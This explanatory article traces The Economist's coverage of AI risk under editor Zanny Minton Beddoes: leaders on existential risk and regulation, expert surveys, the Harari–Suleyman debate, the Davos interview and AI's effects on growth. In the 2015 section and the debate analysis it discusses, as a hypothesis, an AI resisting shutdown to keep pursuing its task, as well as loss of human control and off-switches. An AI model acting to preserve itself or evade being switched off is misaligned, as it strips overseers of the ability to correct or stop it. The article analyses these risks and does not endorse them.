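# Zanny Minton Beddoes and The Economist on the promise and risks of artificial intelligence

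## The editor, the paper and its first positions on AI risk and rules, 2015 to 2024

Zanny Minton Beddoes (born July 1967) is a British journalist and the editor-in-chief of The Economist, a London weekly founded in 1843 that still calls itself a newspaper. When she took the job in February 2015, artificial intelligence (AI) mostly meant software that could recognise faces or transcribe speech. Eight years later the paper was debating in its editorials whether AI might wipe out humanity. Its position changed less than the technology did over that period. It held that the fear was worth considering but probably overdone, and that governments should write rules for nearer harms first.

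Minton Beddoes studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and took a master's degree at Harvard. She then advised Poland's finance minister as part of a small group led by the economist Jeffrey Sachs, and spent two years as an economist at the International Monetary Fund. The Economist hired her in 1994 as its emerging-markets correspondent. She became economics editor in 1996, working from Washington, and later business affairs editor, responsible for the business, finance and science pages. Fortune's *The Economist names first woman editor to lead the newsroom* (2015) reported her promotion to editor that January. The paper's editors usually leave after about ten years, under an informal rule. *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable* (Tani, 2026) reports that the board asked her in October 2025 to stay for two more years, while a big shareholder was trying to sell.

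### Who speaks in a leader

A leader is an unsigned editorial that states The Economist's collective view. Most of the weekly edition is unsigned too. The Economist says its journalists argue over the leaders at weekly meetings open to all editorial staff. Several people may work on one article and editors may change it heavily, so the paper credits the result to a "hive mind". However, special reports name their author, a retiring editor signs a farewell editorial, and journalists appear under their own names in audio and video. Letters from the editor are rare. When the paper printed one, *A new chapter* (2015), after Pearson sold its shareholding in August 2015, it felt it had to explain why it was doing so.

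The Economist's articles share a single voice, but the people behind them disagree a good deal. In The Independent's *So what's the secret of 'The Economist'?*, a former staff member remembered a foreign editor who fiercely backed the Vietnam war and a Paris correspondent who was a Trotskyist, and thought many of the journalists were to the left of the paper.

The editor can influence all this. Tani reports that Minton Beddoes has tried to steer the paper rigorously away from the political left, and has said in meetings that she worries about losing Republican readers in America. She also sets the rules on conflicts of interest and keeps the register of journalists' outside interests. But the paper's voice isn't hers alone. Geoffrey Crowther, editor from 1938 to 1956, said anonymity made the editor "not the master but the servant of something far greater than himself".

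As editor, Minton Beddoes is responsible for every leader The Economist has published since February 2015, but she did not necessarily write them or agree with every line. Her own opinions have to come from what she has said under her own name on stage, in interviews and, since late 2025, in The Insider, the paper's video series.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, joined the company's board as a non-executive director in June 2019 and was still on it in 2021. He was also one of the two speakers in the paper's AI debate of September 2023. The board runs the business. A separate group of trustees must approve the choice of editor and holds shares meant to protect editorial independence.

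### Armies, markets and an off-switch

In May 2015, three months into Minton Beddoes's editorship, The Economist ran a leader headlined "The dawn of artificial intelligence". Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had all warned about the technology. The paper thought it would be self-deception to dismiss them as science-fiction fans, and said the question was how to "worry wisely".

It started with what computers could do at the time. Facebook had used deep learning, which trains layers of artificial neurons on large amounts of data, to build a program that recognised individual faces 97% of the time. Such skills were narrow and did not resemble general judgment. They would still help doctors find cancers and bring the internet to people who could not read, but they would also help governments listen to billions of conversations and would probably push many white-collar workers out of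 their jobs.

The Economist thought that machines with superhuman minds and interests of their own were a very long way off and might never be possible. It also doubted that anyone would pay for one, since a self-driving car would not be useful if it had its own ideas about where to go.

The Economist then argued in the leader that people had long been creating autonomous things with superhuman powers and unaligned interests, namely bureaucracies, markets and armies. Each needs some freedom to function and can do great harm. Societies have coped by putting armies under civilian control, regulating markets and making bureaucracies open and accountable. The paper concluded that AI systems should also be open to scrutiny and, because no designer can foresee every circumstance, should have an off-switch.

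The analogy is good up to a point. An army consists of people, who move at human speed and can refuse an order or talk to a reporter, whereas software offers neither protection. The idea of an off-switch is even weaker, because somebody has to notice the trouble in time and the system has to let them act. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, has argued that any sufficiently capable system will try to stay in existence because it can't finish its task otherwise. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), by the American research group AI Impacts, put Russell's argument to machine-learning researchers. It found that 82% considered it at least a moderately important problem and only 4% said it was not a real problem.

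### The April 2023 leader

The paper returned to the phrase eight years later, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within two months, 100m people had used the chatbot. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's top model, for at least six months. Musk was among the letter's backers, who included more than 1,000 researchers and industry leaders by the count in the Los Angeles Times' *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024). The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and that products already on the market could stay there.

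On April 22nd 2023, The Economist briefly addressed the threat to jobs in *How to worry wisely about artificial intelligence*. It argued that new technology had so far created work to replace what it destroyed, and that a sudden shock was possible but there was no sign of one.

It then turned to existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It said that experts were divided, and cited figures from the 2022 survey. Of the AI researchers surveyed, 48% saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction, 25% put the chance at zero, and the median answer was 5%.

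AI Impacts sent the survey to about 4,271 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied, some only in part, a response rate of 17%. It asked them to assume that machines would at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The 5% is therefore conditional on such machines existing, and it has no deadline. The leader mentioned neither point. The median answer for the extremely good outcome was 10%. The answers were also noisy, since a separate question about extinction through human failure to control AI drew a median of 10%, double the figure for extinction from AI generally, although the first is only one way the second could happen.

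The survey closed in early August 2022, before ChatGPT existed. When researchers repeated it in 2023, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). On the direct question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, the median was again 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was about three times the median, which implies that a minority were very worried.

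The Economist said that such scenarios "should not be dismissed" and then gave its reasons for marking them down:

- They involved a great deal of guesswork, and a leap from the technology of the day.
- Many of them gave a future AI unlimited energy, money and computing power, which are scarce and which people could deny to a rogue system.
- Experts tend to overstate the risks in their own area, compared with other forecasters.
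- Musk was launching an AI company, and stood to gain if his rivals downed tools.

The last of these points is fair about Musk but isn't evidence about the other signatories. The first is no better a reason for calm than for panic, since both would rest on guesswork. The second and third are stronger, and the third can be checked.

The paper concluded that heavy regulation or a pause would be an over-reaction, and that nobody could enforce a pause. It said governments still needed to regulate AI, but "for more mundane reasons than saving humanity", namely bias, privacy and intellectual property. It compared several approaches. Britain proposed no new rules or regulators, and America was doing much the same. The European Union (EU) planned to classify uses of AI by risk, require stricter monitoring and disclosure for riskier uses, and ban a few. Some critics wanted AI treated like medicines,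 with a dedicated regulator and approval before release, and China was already making firms register their products and pass a security review.

The Economist's position was closest to the EU's, which is slightly surprising for a classically liberal paper. It reasoned that if AI was as important as cars, planes and medicines, it would need new rules as they had, and that a light-touch approach would probably not be enough. But it found the EU's classification too elaborate and preferred general principles. It wanted rules that would compel firms to disclose how they train, run and monitor their systems, and to submit to inspections.

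Stronger measures might become appropriate later. These included a dedicated regulator and, "should plausible evidence emerge of existential risk", treaties like those on nuclear weapons. To watch for that evidence, governments could set up a body modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. It could also study AI safety and ethics, on which companies lack the incentive to spend as much as society might wish.

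The plan is coherent, but its trigger is weak. The leader never specified what would count as plausible evidence, and the plan depends on a warning arriving well before the harm. There is also a tension in the argument for the CERN-like body. If companies underspend on safety because the public bears much of the harm when things go wrong, that is a reason for rules aimed at the worst outcomes as well as the mundane ones.

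### Do the experts exaggerate?

A companion article in the same issue, "How generative models could go wrong", gave the evidence for the claim about experts. Philip Tetlock, of the University of Pennsylvania, and Ezra Karger, of the Chicago Federal Reserve, had asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting events) how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median expert said 3.9% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. To explain the gap, The Economist suggested that people may go into AI research because they already think AI is momentous, and that experts may be less sensitive than forecasters to differences between small probabilities.

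The expert figure was slightly lower when the results were published. Rose Hadshar wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament. She gives 3% for the experts and the same 0.38% for the superforecasters. The expert median is based on 29 people.

The comparison shows that experts gave higher estimates, but it can't show that they overstate the risk, because a gap between two guesses doesn't reveal which group is nearer the truth. Some evidence does support the paper's view. The forecasters who best predicted other participants' answers also tended to give lower risks, and among the five top-scoring AI experts the median fell to 0.24%. But five is a very small sample, and Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage in predicting answers came from predicting one another's.

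The selection story also has some support. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted the tournament report's figures on effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI. About 42% of the experts, across all the tournament's subjects, had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. The story fits the 2022 survey much less well. Its respondents were conference authors in general, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, so it is not obvious that fear of AI led them to the field.

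Later results count against the idea that superforecasters saw AI more clearly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers scored the 38 questions that had been resolved and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, the superforecasters' average was 9.7% and the experts' was 24.6%.

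The superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk depended partly on their expectation of slow progress in AI. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters who had put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.225% raised it to 1% when told to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly all the intellectual work people do, would arrive by 2070. But the Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful link between accuracy on the short-run questions and views on the long-run risks, so none of this proves the experts right about extinction.

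Even if the superforecasters were exactly right, AI would have a 0.38% chance, or about one in 260, of causing human extinction. That is five times the chance they gave nuclear war. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 for reducing such risks, they gave AI the largest share. The comparison may help the case against a pause, which would be costly and hard to police, but it gives very little support to the idea that saving humanity is not among the reasons to regulate. Forecasters also disagreed about whether people would keep resources away from a dangerous system. Some in the tournament expected people to give AI control of critical systems simply because it would be so much more efficient.

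### From Bletchley to California

Britain invited about 100 world leaders and technology executives to an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1st and 2nd 2023. A few days earlier The Economist published *Of evils and evals* (2023), a report in the Business section rather than a leader. It found plenty of will to act but very little agreement on what to worry about, what the rules should target or who should enforce them. AI companies had begun lobbying for regulation, but wanted it confined to extreme risks and the most powerful "frontier" models. Others thought talk of extreme risks distracted from threats such as AI-generated political lies. The article also noted that any rule would depend on "evals", tests of what a model can do and how dangerous it might be, which were still more art than science.

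The Economist hoped for modest results from the summit, perhaps an endorsement of the voluntary commitments that the White House had negotiated with AI firms, and a scientific panel like the one on climate change. The outcome was close to this. According to Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, leading firms agreed to give deeper access to their models for safety testing, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, agreed to lead a first report on the state of AI science. Binding regulation was never a goal, as Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, wanted to understand AI before making rules for it.

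In August 2024 the paper reported in an explainer, *Risks and rules*, that existential risk had dominated the debate after ChatGPT, then provoked a backlash from critics who thought bias, disinformation and the misuse of copyrighted work more pressing. At the second summit, in Seoul that May, discussion had shifted towards these concerns. The paper approved of the shift, writing that for lawmakers "it makes sense to focus on attending to existing harms", for instance by criminalising deepfakes or auditing the systems that government agencies use. An explainer carries less weight than a leader, but this judgment matches the paper's position of April 2023. The EU's AI Act had come into force on August 1st, with strict duties for only the most powerful models. America relied on an executive order from President Joe Biden, which made firms report the largest training runs and share the results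 of safety tests.

The most contested proposal of the year was California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have set standards for safety testing and liability for advanced models and required firms to build in a "kill switch". *Risks and rules* took no side on the bill. It only joked about "The Terminator" haunting Hollywood's home state, although *The Economist* itself had asked for an off-switch in 2015.

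Others wanted faster rules. In May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, 25 leading AI scientists argued in the journal *Science* that governments had done too little since the Bletchley summit. One of them, Philip Torr, said in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) that the world had agreed on the need for action and should now move from vague proposals to concrete commitments. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) called the bill reasonable and "direly needed". The Los Angeles Times also backed the bill as an important first step.

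This is hard to dismiss because much of the supporting material had appeared in The Economist. If the tests for dangerous abilities are more art than science, then a lack of evidence of danger is weak evidence of safety, and a policy of waiting for evidence may wait too long. The companion article of April 2023 had closed with a 1960 warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that people may be too slow to control their machines, like a driver who reacts only once the car has hit the wall. The paper's best defence also came from its own reporting, which had found no agreement on which problem to solve. An early law could easily have targeted the wrong one, and would then have been awkward to undo.

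California's legislature passed the bill in late August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom, who said it "had created its own weather system", vetoed it, according to *California's AI Act Vetoed* in Communications of the ACM. The veto left Biden's executive order as America's most important legal instrument on AI, and state lawmakers were already worried that Donald Trump would scrap it if he won.

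## The Harari–Suleyman debate and her other public remarks, 2023 to 2024

On September 11th 2023, seven weeks before the Bletchley summit, Minton Beddoes recorded a conversation in London with two men who disagreed about whether people could keep control of AI. The Economist released it as the film *Mustafa Suleyman & Yuval Noah Harari* (2023). Harari is an Israeli historian who wrote the bestseller *Sapiens*. Suleyman was running Inflection AI, a start-up with a chatbot called Pi, and had just published *The Coming Wave*, a book about the dangers of the technology he was building. At the start, Minton Beddoes introduced Suleyman as a friend of the paper and a fellow director on its board.

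### A picture of 2028

In The Economist's recording, Minton Beddoes began with a claim from Suleyman's book that AI might plausibly match people at a wide range of tasks within three to five years, and asked what the world would look like in 2028. Suleyman said computers had spent a decade getting good at classifying text, pictures and sound, and could now produce them too. He said that over the next five years the leading companies would train models more than 1,000 times larger than GPT-4, and that new abilities tended to emerge with each tenfold increase in computing power. He expected the next ability to be planning, which would let a model carry out a series of actions instead of writing a single answer.

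Minton Beddoes wanted something more concrete: "Tell me what my life will be like in 2028." Suleyman replied with a test he had proposed as a successor to the Turing test, which judges a machine by its conversation. In his test, an AI gets $100,000 and three months to research a market, design a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate the price and collect the revenue. He thought it quite likely that within five years a system could do most, but not all, of this by itself.

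Harari said that, as an outsider, he couldn't judge how likely this was, but that if Suleyman was right, it meant the end of human-dominated history. He argued that people had made the decisions about how to use every earlier technology. President Truman decided to bomb Hiroshima, and a printing press could only copy ideas people had already had. AI would be able to make decisions and come up with ideas by itself, so power would move away from people, even if nobody died. Fortune (2023) reported the next day that he had made the same argument at CogX, a technology festival.

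"I'm an optimist at heart," Minton Beddoes said, and asked to hear about the benefits before the terrible things. Suleyman said a kilo of grain had taken 50 times more labour to produce a century ago, and that intelligence would probably get cheaper in the same way. He expected better health, faster science, help with climate change and a sort of personal chief of staff in everyone's pocket. Harari didn't dispute this. He thought the benefits were why people would accept the risks, and worried that the deal would not be worth it. He also thought intelligence was overrated, since humans are both the most intelligent and the most destructive species on the planet.

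While listing the benefits, Suleyman said that the abilities of AI systems "don't just naturally emerge from the models", because engineers work to put them there. This is hard to reconcile with his remark a few minutes earlier that new abilities emerge with each jump in computing power. The inconsistency matters because his case for control depends on engineers being able to choose what a model can do. Nobody challenged him on it at the time.

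### Jobs and democracy

Minton Beddoes took the risks in "order of badness", starting with jobs. Speaking as an economist by training, she said history suggested that machines would not destroy all the jobs. People who fear this are usually committing the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to go round. Suleyman expected no significant threat to jobs for 10 to 20 years. He wouldn't guess about 30 to 50 years ahead, because people had recently been sure that machines would never be creative or show empathy.

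Harari agreed that a world without jobs was unlikely in the next few decades, but he worried about the transition and where the new jobs would be. He said three years of 25% unemployment had helped bring Hitler to power, so even a few bad years could be dangerous. California might need more engineers and yoga trainers while Guatemala and Pakistan lost their textile industries. Suleyman replied that full employment was never the point of civilisation and that taxes could spread the gains. Harari couldn't imagine the American government taxing Californian companies to retrain Pakistani textile workers.

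The lump-of-labour point is a good answer to the claim that work will run out, but it doesn't address Harari's worry about who loses and how fast. Minton Beddoes had also asked about AIs that are better than people at everything. No earlier machine came close to that, so history is a weaker guide here than usual.

She then reminded Harari that he had written that liberal democracy was born of the Industrial Revolution, and asked whether democracy would survive a fundamental change in the economic system. Harari thought information technology mattered as well. A democracy is a conversation, he said, and millions of people spread over a whole country couldn't hold one until they had newspapers, the telegraph and radio. The conversation could collapse if bots posing as people flooded the internet and nobody knew who was real. He had made a related argument in an essay for the paper that year,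 *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, in which he used "operating system" to mean the language on which civilisation runs. He proposed treating fake people like fake money, which governments ban strictly because the financial system depends on trust.

Suleyman was less worried than Harari about trust. Hundreds of millions of people had gained the means to publish over the previous 30 years, and he thought they had adapted very well. But he wanted the same ban, and said nobody should be able to put a "digital Zanny" on Twitter to talk nonsense. Both men also agreed that bots have no right to free speech. They spent less time on how to enforce the ban. Suleyman said technical mechanisms existed but didn't describe any.

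Minton Beddoes then cited The Economist's own coverage, which had concluded that AI would have a relatively small effect on elections in the short term because there was already so little trust. She called this a "double edged answer". It supports Harari's view of how bad things were and Suleyman's view that AI had not yet made them much worse.

### The limits each man proposed

Who would impose any of this? Minton Beddoes asked Suleyman about a worry in his book, that AI would weaken the nation state just as people needed it to make the rules. Suleyman agreed that governments were struggling with polarisation and lost trust. In the meantime companies had begun to agree on voluntary limits, which he admitted might not reassure people at all. He favoured a precautionary principle, under which society would give up some benefits for a few years until it understood the harms better. When she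 asked what should actually be done, he had a good many proposals, and added to them as the conversation went on:

- Developers should attack their own models in the open, for instance by trying to extract instructions for a biological weapon. They should share the weaknesses they find, as aviation companies share what they learn from black boxes after an accident.
- Nobody should use AI for electioneering or to counterfeit people.
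- Companies that want to experiment with autonomous systems, or with AI that improves its own code, should need licences, audits and independent oversight, much as suppliers of nuclear technology do.
- An international panel, like the one on climate change, should establish what AI systems can do. Suleyman said he would give trusted, impartial experts access to everything at Inflection.

He also called the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, very sensible. The offer of access was generous but depended on Suleyman staying to honour it. By March 2024 he was chief executive of Microsoft AI, according to Intelligence Squared's *Mustafa Suleyman on Intelligence and Power in the Twenty-First Century*.

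Harari proposed fewer measures than Suleyman. He supported the ban on fake people but otherwise distrusted rigid rules, and he wanted new institutions that could understand the technology and react quickly. He said only the companies understood it, while most governments seemed clueless and universities had far less money and talent. An outside body would need staff, technology and public trust, he said, and he didn't know whether people were capable of creating one.

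One pointed question was what would stop an angry teenager in a small town from using an open-source model, which anyone can download, to shut down the local hospital. Suleyman had said earlier that such models were probably 12 to 18 months behind the best, and had called himself a huge fan of the people who build them. He replied that there was no easy answer. Useful technologies get cheaper and spread, he said, and in 30 years people would be able to experiment in their garages. He compared this with desktop machines that cost about $20,000 and can already make new and possibly dangerous molecules.

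### Aliens or tools

Suleyman called this "containment", which reminded Minton Beddoes of George Kennan, the American diplomat behind the cold-war policy of that name. She asked whether arms-control treaties were the right model when relations between America and China were so tense. Harari thought rivalry was the biggest problem. He said humans might contain a common threat if they were united, but an arms race would make containment almost impossible. He compared AI to an alien fleet due in five years, but coming from the laboratory instead of from space. The aliens might be nice and might cure cancer, but nobody could be sure.

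Minton Beddoes said of Suleyman to Harari, "He's sitting right next to you, the creator of the aliens." Suleyman found the comparison of AI to aliens unhelpful. He said an alien has agency by default, whereas AI systems would be tools that people apply in narrow settings. Harari replied that AI systems could potentially have agency, unlike a bomb or a printing press, and asked how people could stop something more intelligent than themselves from developing it.

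Minton Beddoes came closest to taking a side here. She told Suleyman that one could see a problem without going as far as Harari, because AI had already developed faster than its makers expected and they couldn't quite predict what powers it would have. Testing wouldn't solve this, she said, because "you can't pressure test for everything in advance." Relying on the companies therefore became riskier, she argued, as the systems got more capable. Suleyman called it a very fair question and again answered with the precautionary principle.

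Harari described a disaster less dramatic than a killer virus. In his scenario, an AI invents financial products too complicated for any human to understand, makes billions of dollars and then brings down the world economy, while presidents and finance ministers have no idea what is happening. Minton Beddoes said it was easy to paint pictures that made you want to jump off the nearest cliff. She then returned to geopolitics and asked whether it was sensible for a country to rule out a capability if the other side would not.

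Suleyman said the West had to stand behind its values and avoid a race to the bottom. Harari "completely" agreed, and wanted a coalition of the willing. A country that bans bots from impersonating people protects its own society even if others refuse to join in. But a national ban offers much less protection from the capabilities that worried Suleyman most, because a country that forbids self-improving AI is still exposed to whatever a rival builds.

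### Whether the old methods would work

Harari was right that AI, unlike a bomb, might act without a human decision, but he overstated the difference. The Economist had pointed out in a 2015 leader that armies and markets also act with some independence, and that societies have learned to restrain them. Even the financial catastrophe Harari described was a larger version of the one bankers caused without AI in 2008.

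Suleyman answered that engineers can leave agency out. But he had already predicted that they would put it in. Within five years, he expected a system that spends $100,000 over three months and negotiates with suppliers by phone, which is not a tool in a narrow setting. The disagreement was therefore more about what companies would choose to do than about what engineers could do, and Suleyman's own forecast of those choices supports Harari's side.

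Harari's argument also had a gap, because he asked how anyone could stop a very intelligent system from developing agency but never explained why intelligence should produce agency. Stuart Russell's argument about self-preservation would have helped. It applies only once somebody has given the system a task to pursue, but Suleyman was proposing to give it one.

Nuclear licensing works largely because the materials are scarce and hard to make. Training the biggest models in 2023 was similarly limited because few companies could afford it, but open models were only 12 to 18 months behind. On Suleyman's figures, licensing the leading companies would give governments perhaps a year and a half before others reached the same ability, unless governments also restricted open models. The aviation industry can learn from its accidents because one crash doesn't end aviation. That approach suits AI failures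 of a similar size but doesn't help with one that nobody can recover from.

The old methods could probably manage known dangers at a few large companies for some years. They do very little about the teenager, as Suleyman more or less admitted.

### What the chair let pass

Minton Beddoes was good at making abstract answers concrete, and much of the best material came from her follow-up questions. But she had set out to rank the risks by how bad they were, with human extinction as the yardstick, and never quite finished. After discussing jobs, democracy and the nation state, she described guessing the odds of extinction as a "parlor game" among people in the field. She said it was good that people were thinking about it early, then moved on to remedies. Neither guest had to say how likely he thought extinction was, or why, whereas the paper's April leader had at least included numbers.

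Near the end she asked Suleyman why he carried on. He said that Pi was one of the safest systems in the world and that none of the known tricks for getting round a chatbot's safeguards worked on it. This was a very strong claim, and he had a commercial interest in making it. She had just told him that relying on the companies was risky, so this was the obvious moment to ask how an outsider could check. Instead she asked Harari whether humanity would come to regret the technology. Harari said it might. He thought AI was still at the amoeba stage and could reach Tyrannosaurus rex in 20 years. If people put a dollar into developing their own minds for every dollar they put into AI, he said, things would be all right, but he didn't see that happening.

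### Notes to readers and an evening with Kissinger

In her weekly note to subscribers, sent with The Economist's *How AI can revolutionise science*, she called the interview "well worth a watch" and contrasted Harari's "end of human history" with that week's cover, which she said struck "a more optimistic tone". She did not say which she found more convincing. The Economist sent a similar note with the April 2023 issue, expressing both excitement and anxiety about the new models. It was unsigned but probably hers.

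She interviewed Suleyman about his book a second time that September, on stage at the Tabernacle theatre in London, for Intelligence Squared's *Mustafa Suleyman on the AI Revolution, Part 1* (2023). Earlier that year she had hosted The Economist's podcast *Kissinger on avoiding world war* with her colleague Edward Carr. It drew on more than eight hours of conversation with Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, and its three themes were AI, China and weak American leadership. The transcript, The Economist's *A conversation with Henry Kissinger* (2023), credits the questions to the paper rather than to any one journalist, so it doesn't show what she herself thought.

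### Altman and Nadella at Davos

On January 17th 2024 she interviewed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. OpenAI's board had fired Altman two months earlier and taken him back within days. Microsoft, which reportedly owned 49% of the start-up (The Economist, 2024), had supported him throughout.

Altman said that nobody agreed any more on what AGI meant and that the world would "freak out for two weeks" when it arrived and then get on with life. VentureBeat's *In Davos, Sam Altman softens tone on AGI* (2024) contrasted this reassurance with a February 2023 post in which he had warned that a misaligned superintelligent AGI, one whose goals differed from those its makers intended, could do the world grievous harm.

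Minton Beddoes pressed them on the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under OpenAI's charter, the board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's commercial rights covered only what came before. She asked whether all the arrangements between the two companies would then be "kind of out the window". Altman said that the board would need time to reconsider, and Nadella said that governments would have a say by then. She then asked whether a future board might suddenly declare that it had reached AGI, and reminded them that "You've had some surprises from the OpenAI board." Altman joked that he believed in learning lessons early, while the stakes were relatively low.

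The question was better than the answers. If nobody agrees what AGI means, a contract that changes when AGI arrives gives enormous power to whoever gets to define the term. Neither man said who could overrule the board, or on what grounds.

According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says there's no 'big red button'*, she also raised the public's alarm about machines that know more than people. Altman answered that experts had mostly been wrong about earlier technological revolutions. On whether he would stop if he sensed danger, he said there was no "magic red button" that would blow up the data centre. He was in effect rejecting the kind of off-switch The Economist had asked for in 2015.

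In *The Sam and Satya show* (2024), The Economist's write-up of the interview, Altman says safety comes from many little decisions along the way, such as holding back GPT-4 for seven or eight months. He compares AI with aeroplanes, which bring enormous benefits but occasionally crash. But after a bad crash, regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type, which is fairly close to having a red button.

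*And will it double IT spend to 10% of the World GDP?* quotes Altman supposing that GPT-4 could do 10% of human tasks, probably an overestimate, and wondering whether the next model would manage 12%, 15% or 20%. Nadella imagined spending on information technology doubling from 5% to 10% of a world economy of about $100trn. These figures were illustrations, not forecasts. Nadella added that nobody would make money from AI unless it produced real economic growth.

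## Growth, jobs, investment and China in the economic coverage, 2023 to 2026

In its issue of July 26th 2025, The Economist asked how much economic growth AI might produce. Its editorial began with tech bosses' prediction that AI would beat the average person at every cognitive task within a few years. The technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the magazine as saying that readers did not need "to put high odds on them being right" to see that the claim deserved thought. The accompanying newsletter, *The economics of superintelligence*, was written in the first person, probably by Minton Beddoes. The writer was "both excited and alarmed" after talking to AI's leaders, and thought people underappreciated the economic consequences.

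### How growth could explode

*Eureka all day long* (2025), a long article on growth, examined the Silicon Valley belief that AGI will raise annual growth in GDP, the value of everything an economy produces, to 20-30% or more. The Economist ran it unsigned, but the Society of Professional Economists later posted it under the name of Curr (2025), as *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?*

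An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, while one growing at 20% doubles in 3.8. Over a decade, 2% growth makes an economy about a fifth bigger, and 20% growth makes it about six times as big. The world economy's growth rate has jumped before, from about 0.1% a year until 1700 to 2.8% a year in the 20th century.

Investment alone can't normally produce such a jump, because a firm that keeps buying machines without hiring anyone ends up with idle machines. That limit disappears if the machines can do the workers' jobs. Even then, growth would settle at a constant rate, according to a review of the models by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek. In a made-up example, a dollar of machinery makes 33 cents of output a year, its owners reinvest 30% of that, and 5% of the machinery wears out. Output and the stock of machines then both grow at a steady rate of about 5% a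 year.

Growth can explode only if AI also does the research. Better technology makes AI more capable, and the improved AI then finds more technology. If doubling the stock of technology doubles the yearly additions to it, growth is steady. If it more than doubles them, the growth rate keeps rising, and in the model output becomes infinite on a definite date. Economists call this the singularity. The Economist treated it as proof that the model must break down somewhere, but said that even the first step would be a profound event.

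Epoch AI, a research group, has a model in which growth passes 20% once AI can automate about a third of tasks. Anson Ho of Epoch AI called the model "definitely wrong", although it was hard to say why. The model's ideal investment in AI for 2025 was an implausible $25trn, more than a fifth of the world's annual output.

### The slowest step

The usual objection is that some part of the process will stay slow. The Economist had reported a version of this objection in April 2023. The economist Matt Clancy argued that AI could improve itself in a runaway loop only if it automated research completely. If AI did 90% or even 99% of the work, the part left to humans would hold it back.

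If AI makes 90% of a research project instantaneous and the other 10% takes as long as before, the project finishes ten times faster. That is the limit unless the remaining 10% also speeds up. If AI does the same for 99% of the project, the limit is a hundred times. A laboratory working at that speed would do a century's work in a year, and few people would care that a bottleneck remained. Clancy's argument is therefore good against an infinite loop but much weaker against a very large acceleration.

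The objection is stronger when the bottleneck is outside the laboratory. Tyler Cowen, an economist bullish about AI, told The Economist that energy, regulation, data, sluggish institutions or human stupidity could each hold growth back, and that these constraints matter more as AI gets stronger. Philippe Aghion and colleagues have raised the possibility that ideas run out, since AI might make researchers better at finding ideas without increasing the number left to find.

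Falling prices can also hide progress. Americans spent 43% of their incomes on food in 1909 and spend 11% now, although they buy more calories. Farming became vastly more productive, but people didn't want ten times as much food, so farming now makes up a smaller share of the economy. If AI makes software and films almost free, measured growth will depend more on child care, restaurants and other work that still needs people.

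For the next few years, the argument that bottlenecks will limit growth looks stronger than the argument for an explosion, mainly because nobody can build power stations as fast as software. It gets weaker further ahead, since AI could work on robots and energy too. Investors weren't expecting an explosion. If they had been, real interest rates should have risen sharply, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and firms have more reason to borrow. In a draft paper, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that bond yields had instead fallen, on average, around the release of new AI models. But investors can be wrong, and The Economist pointed out that most forecasts of AI's abilities had been too low.

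Workers' pay would depend on whether AI can do everything a person can. If it can, the cost of running it sets a ceiling on wages, and eventually all income goes to the owners of capital. If people keep an advantage in some tasks, wages could soar but shrink as a share of the economy, which would grow even faster. The Economist thought a displaced office worker might end up between these outcomes, able to afford almost unlimited digital entertainment but less child care than before.

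### From calm to a safety-net

The Economist was calm about jobs at first. In an April 2023 leader, it saw no sign of a sudden shock. That spring it also argued, in *Your job is (probably) safe from artificial intelligence*, that AI could change the world in unimaginable ways without radically disrupting the economy.

The Economist was still fairly calm in January 2026, when it ran a leader mainly about jobs, *Stop panicking about AI. Start preparing*. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, had warned of a "tsunami", and Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, had said governments should ban lay-offs if it "saves society". The paper replied that there was time to adapt. It pointed out that factories took 40 to 50 years to benefit much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work, and that America had added 3m white-collar jobs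 since ChatGPT came out. The paper rejected Dimon's ban and wanted governments to keep labour markets flexible and overhaul education. It told firms that the biggest mistake would be to stop hiring young people.

The comparison with electricity is generous. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory, whereas an office with an internet connection can start using a new model the day it comes out. Habits and procedures still take time to change, but probably less than 40 years.

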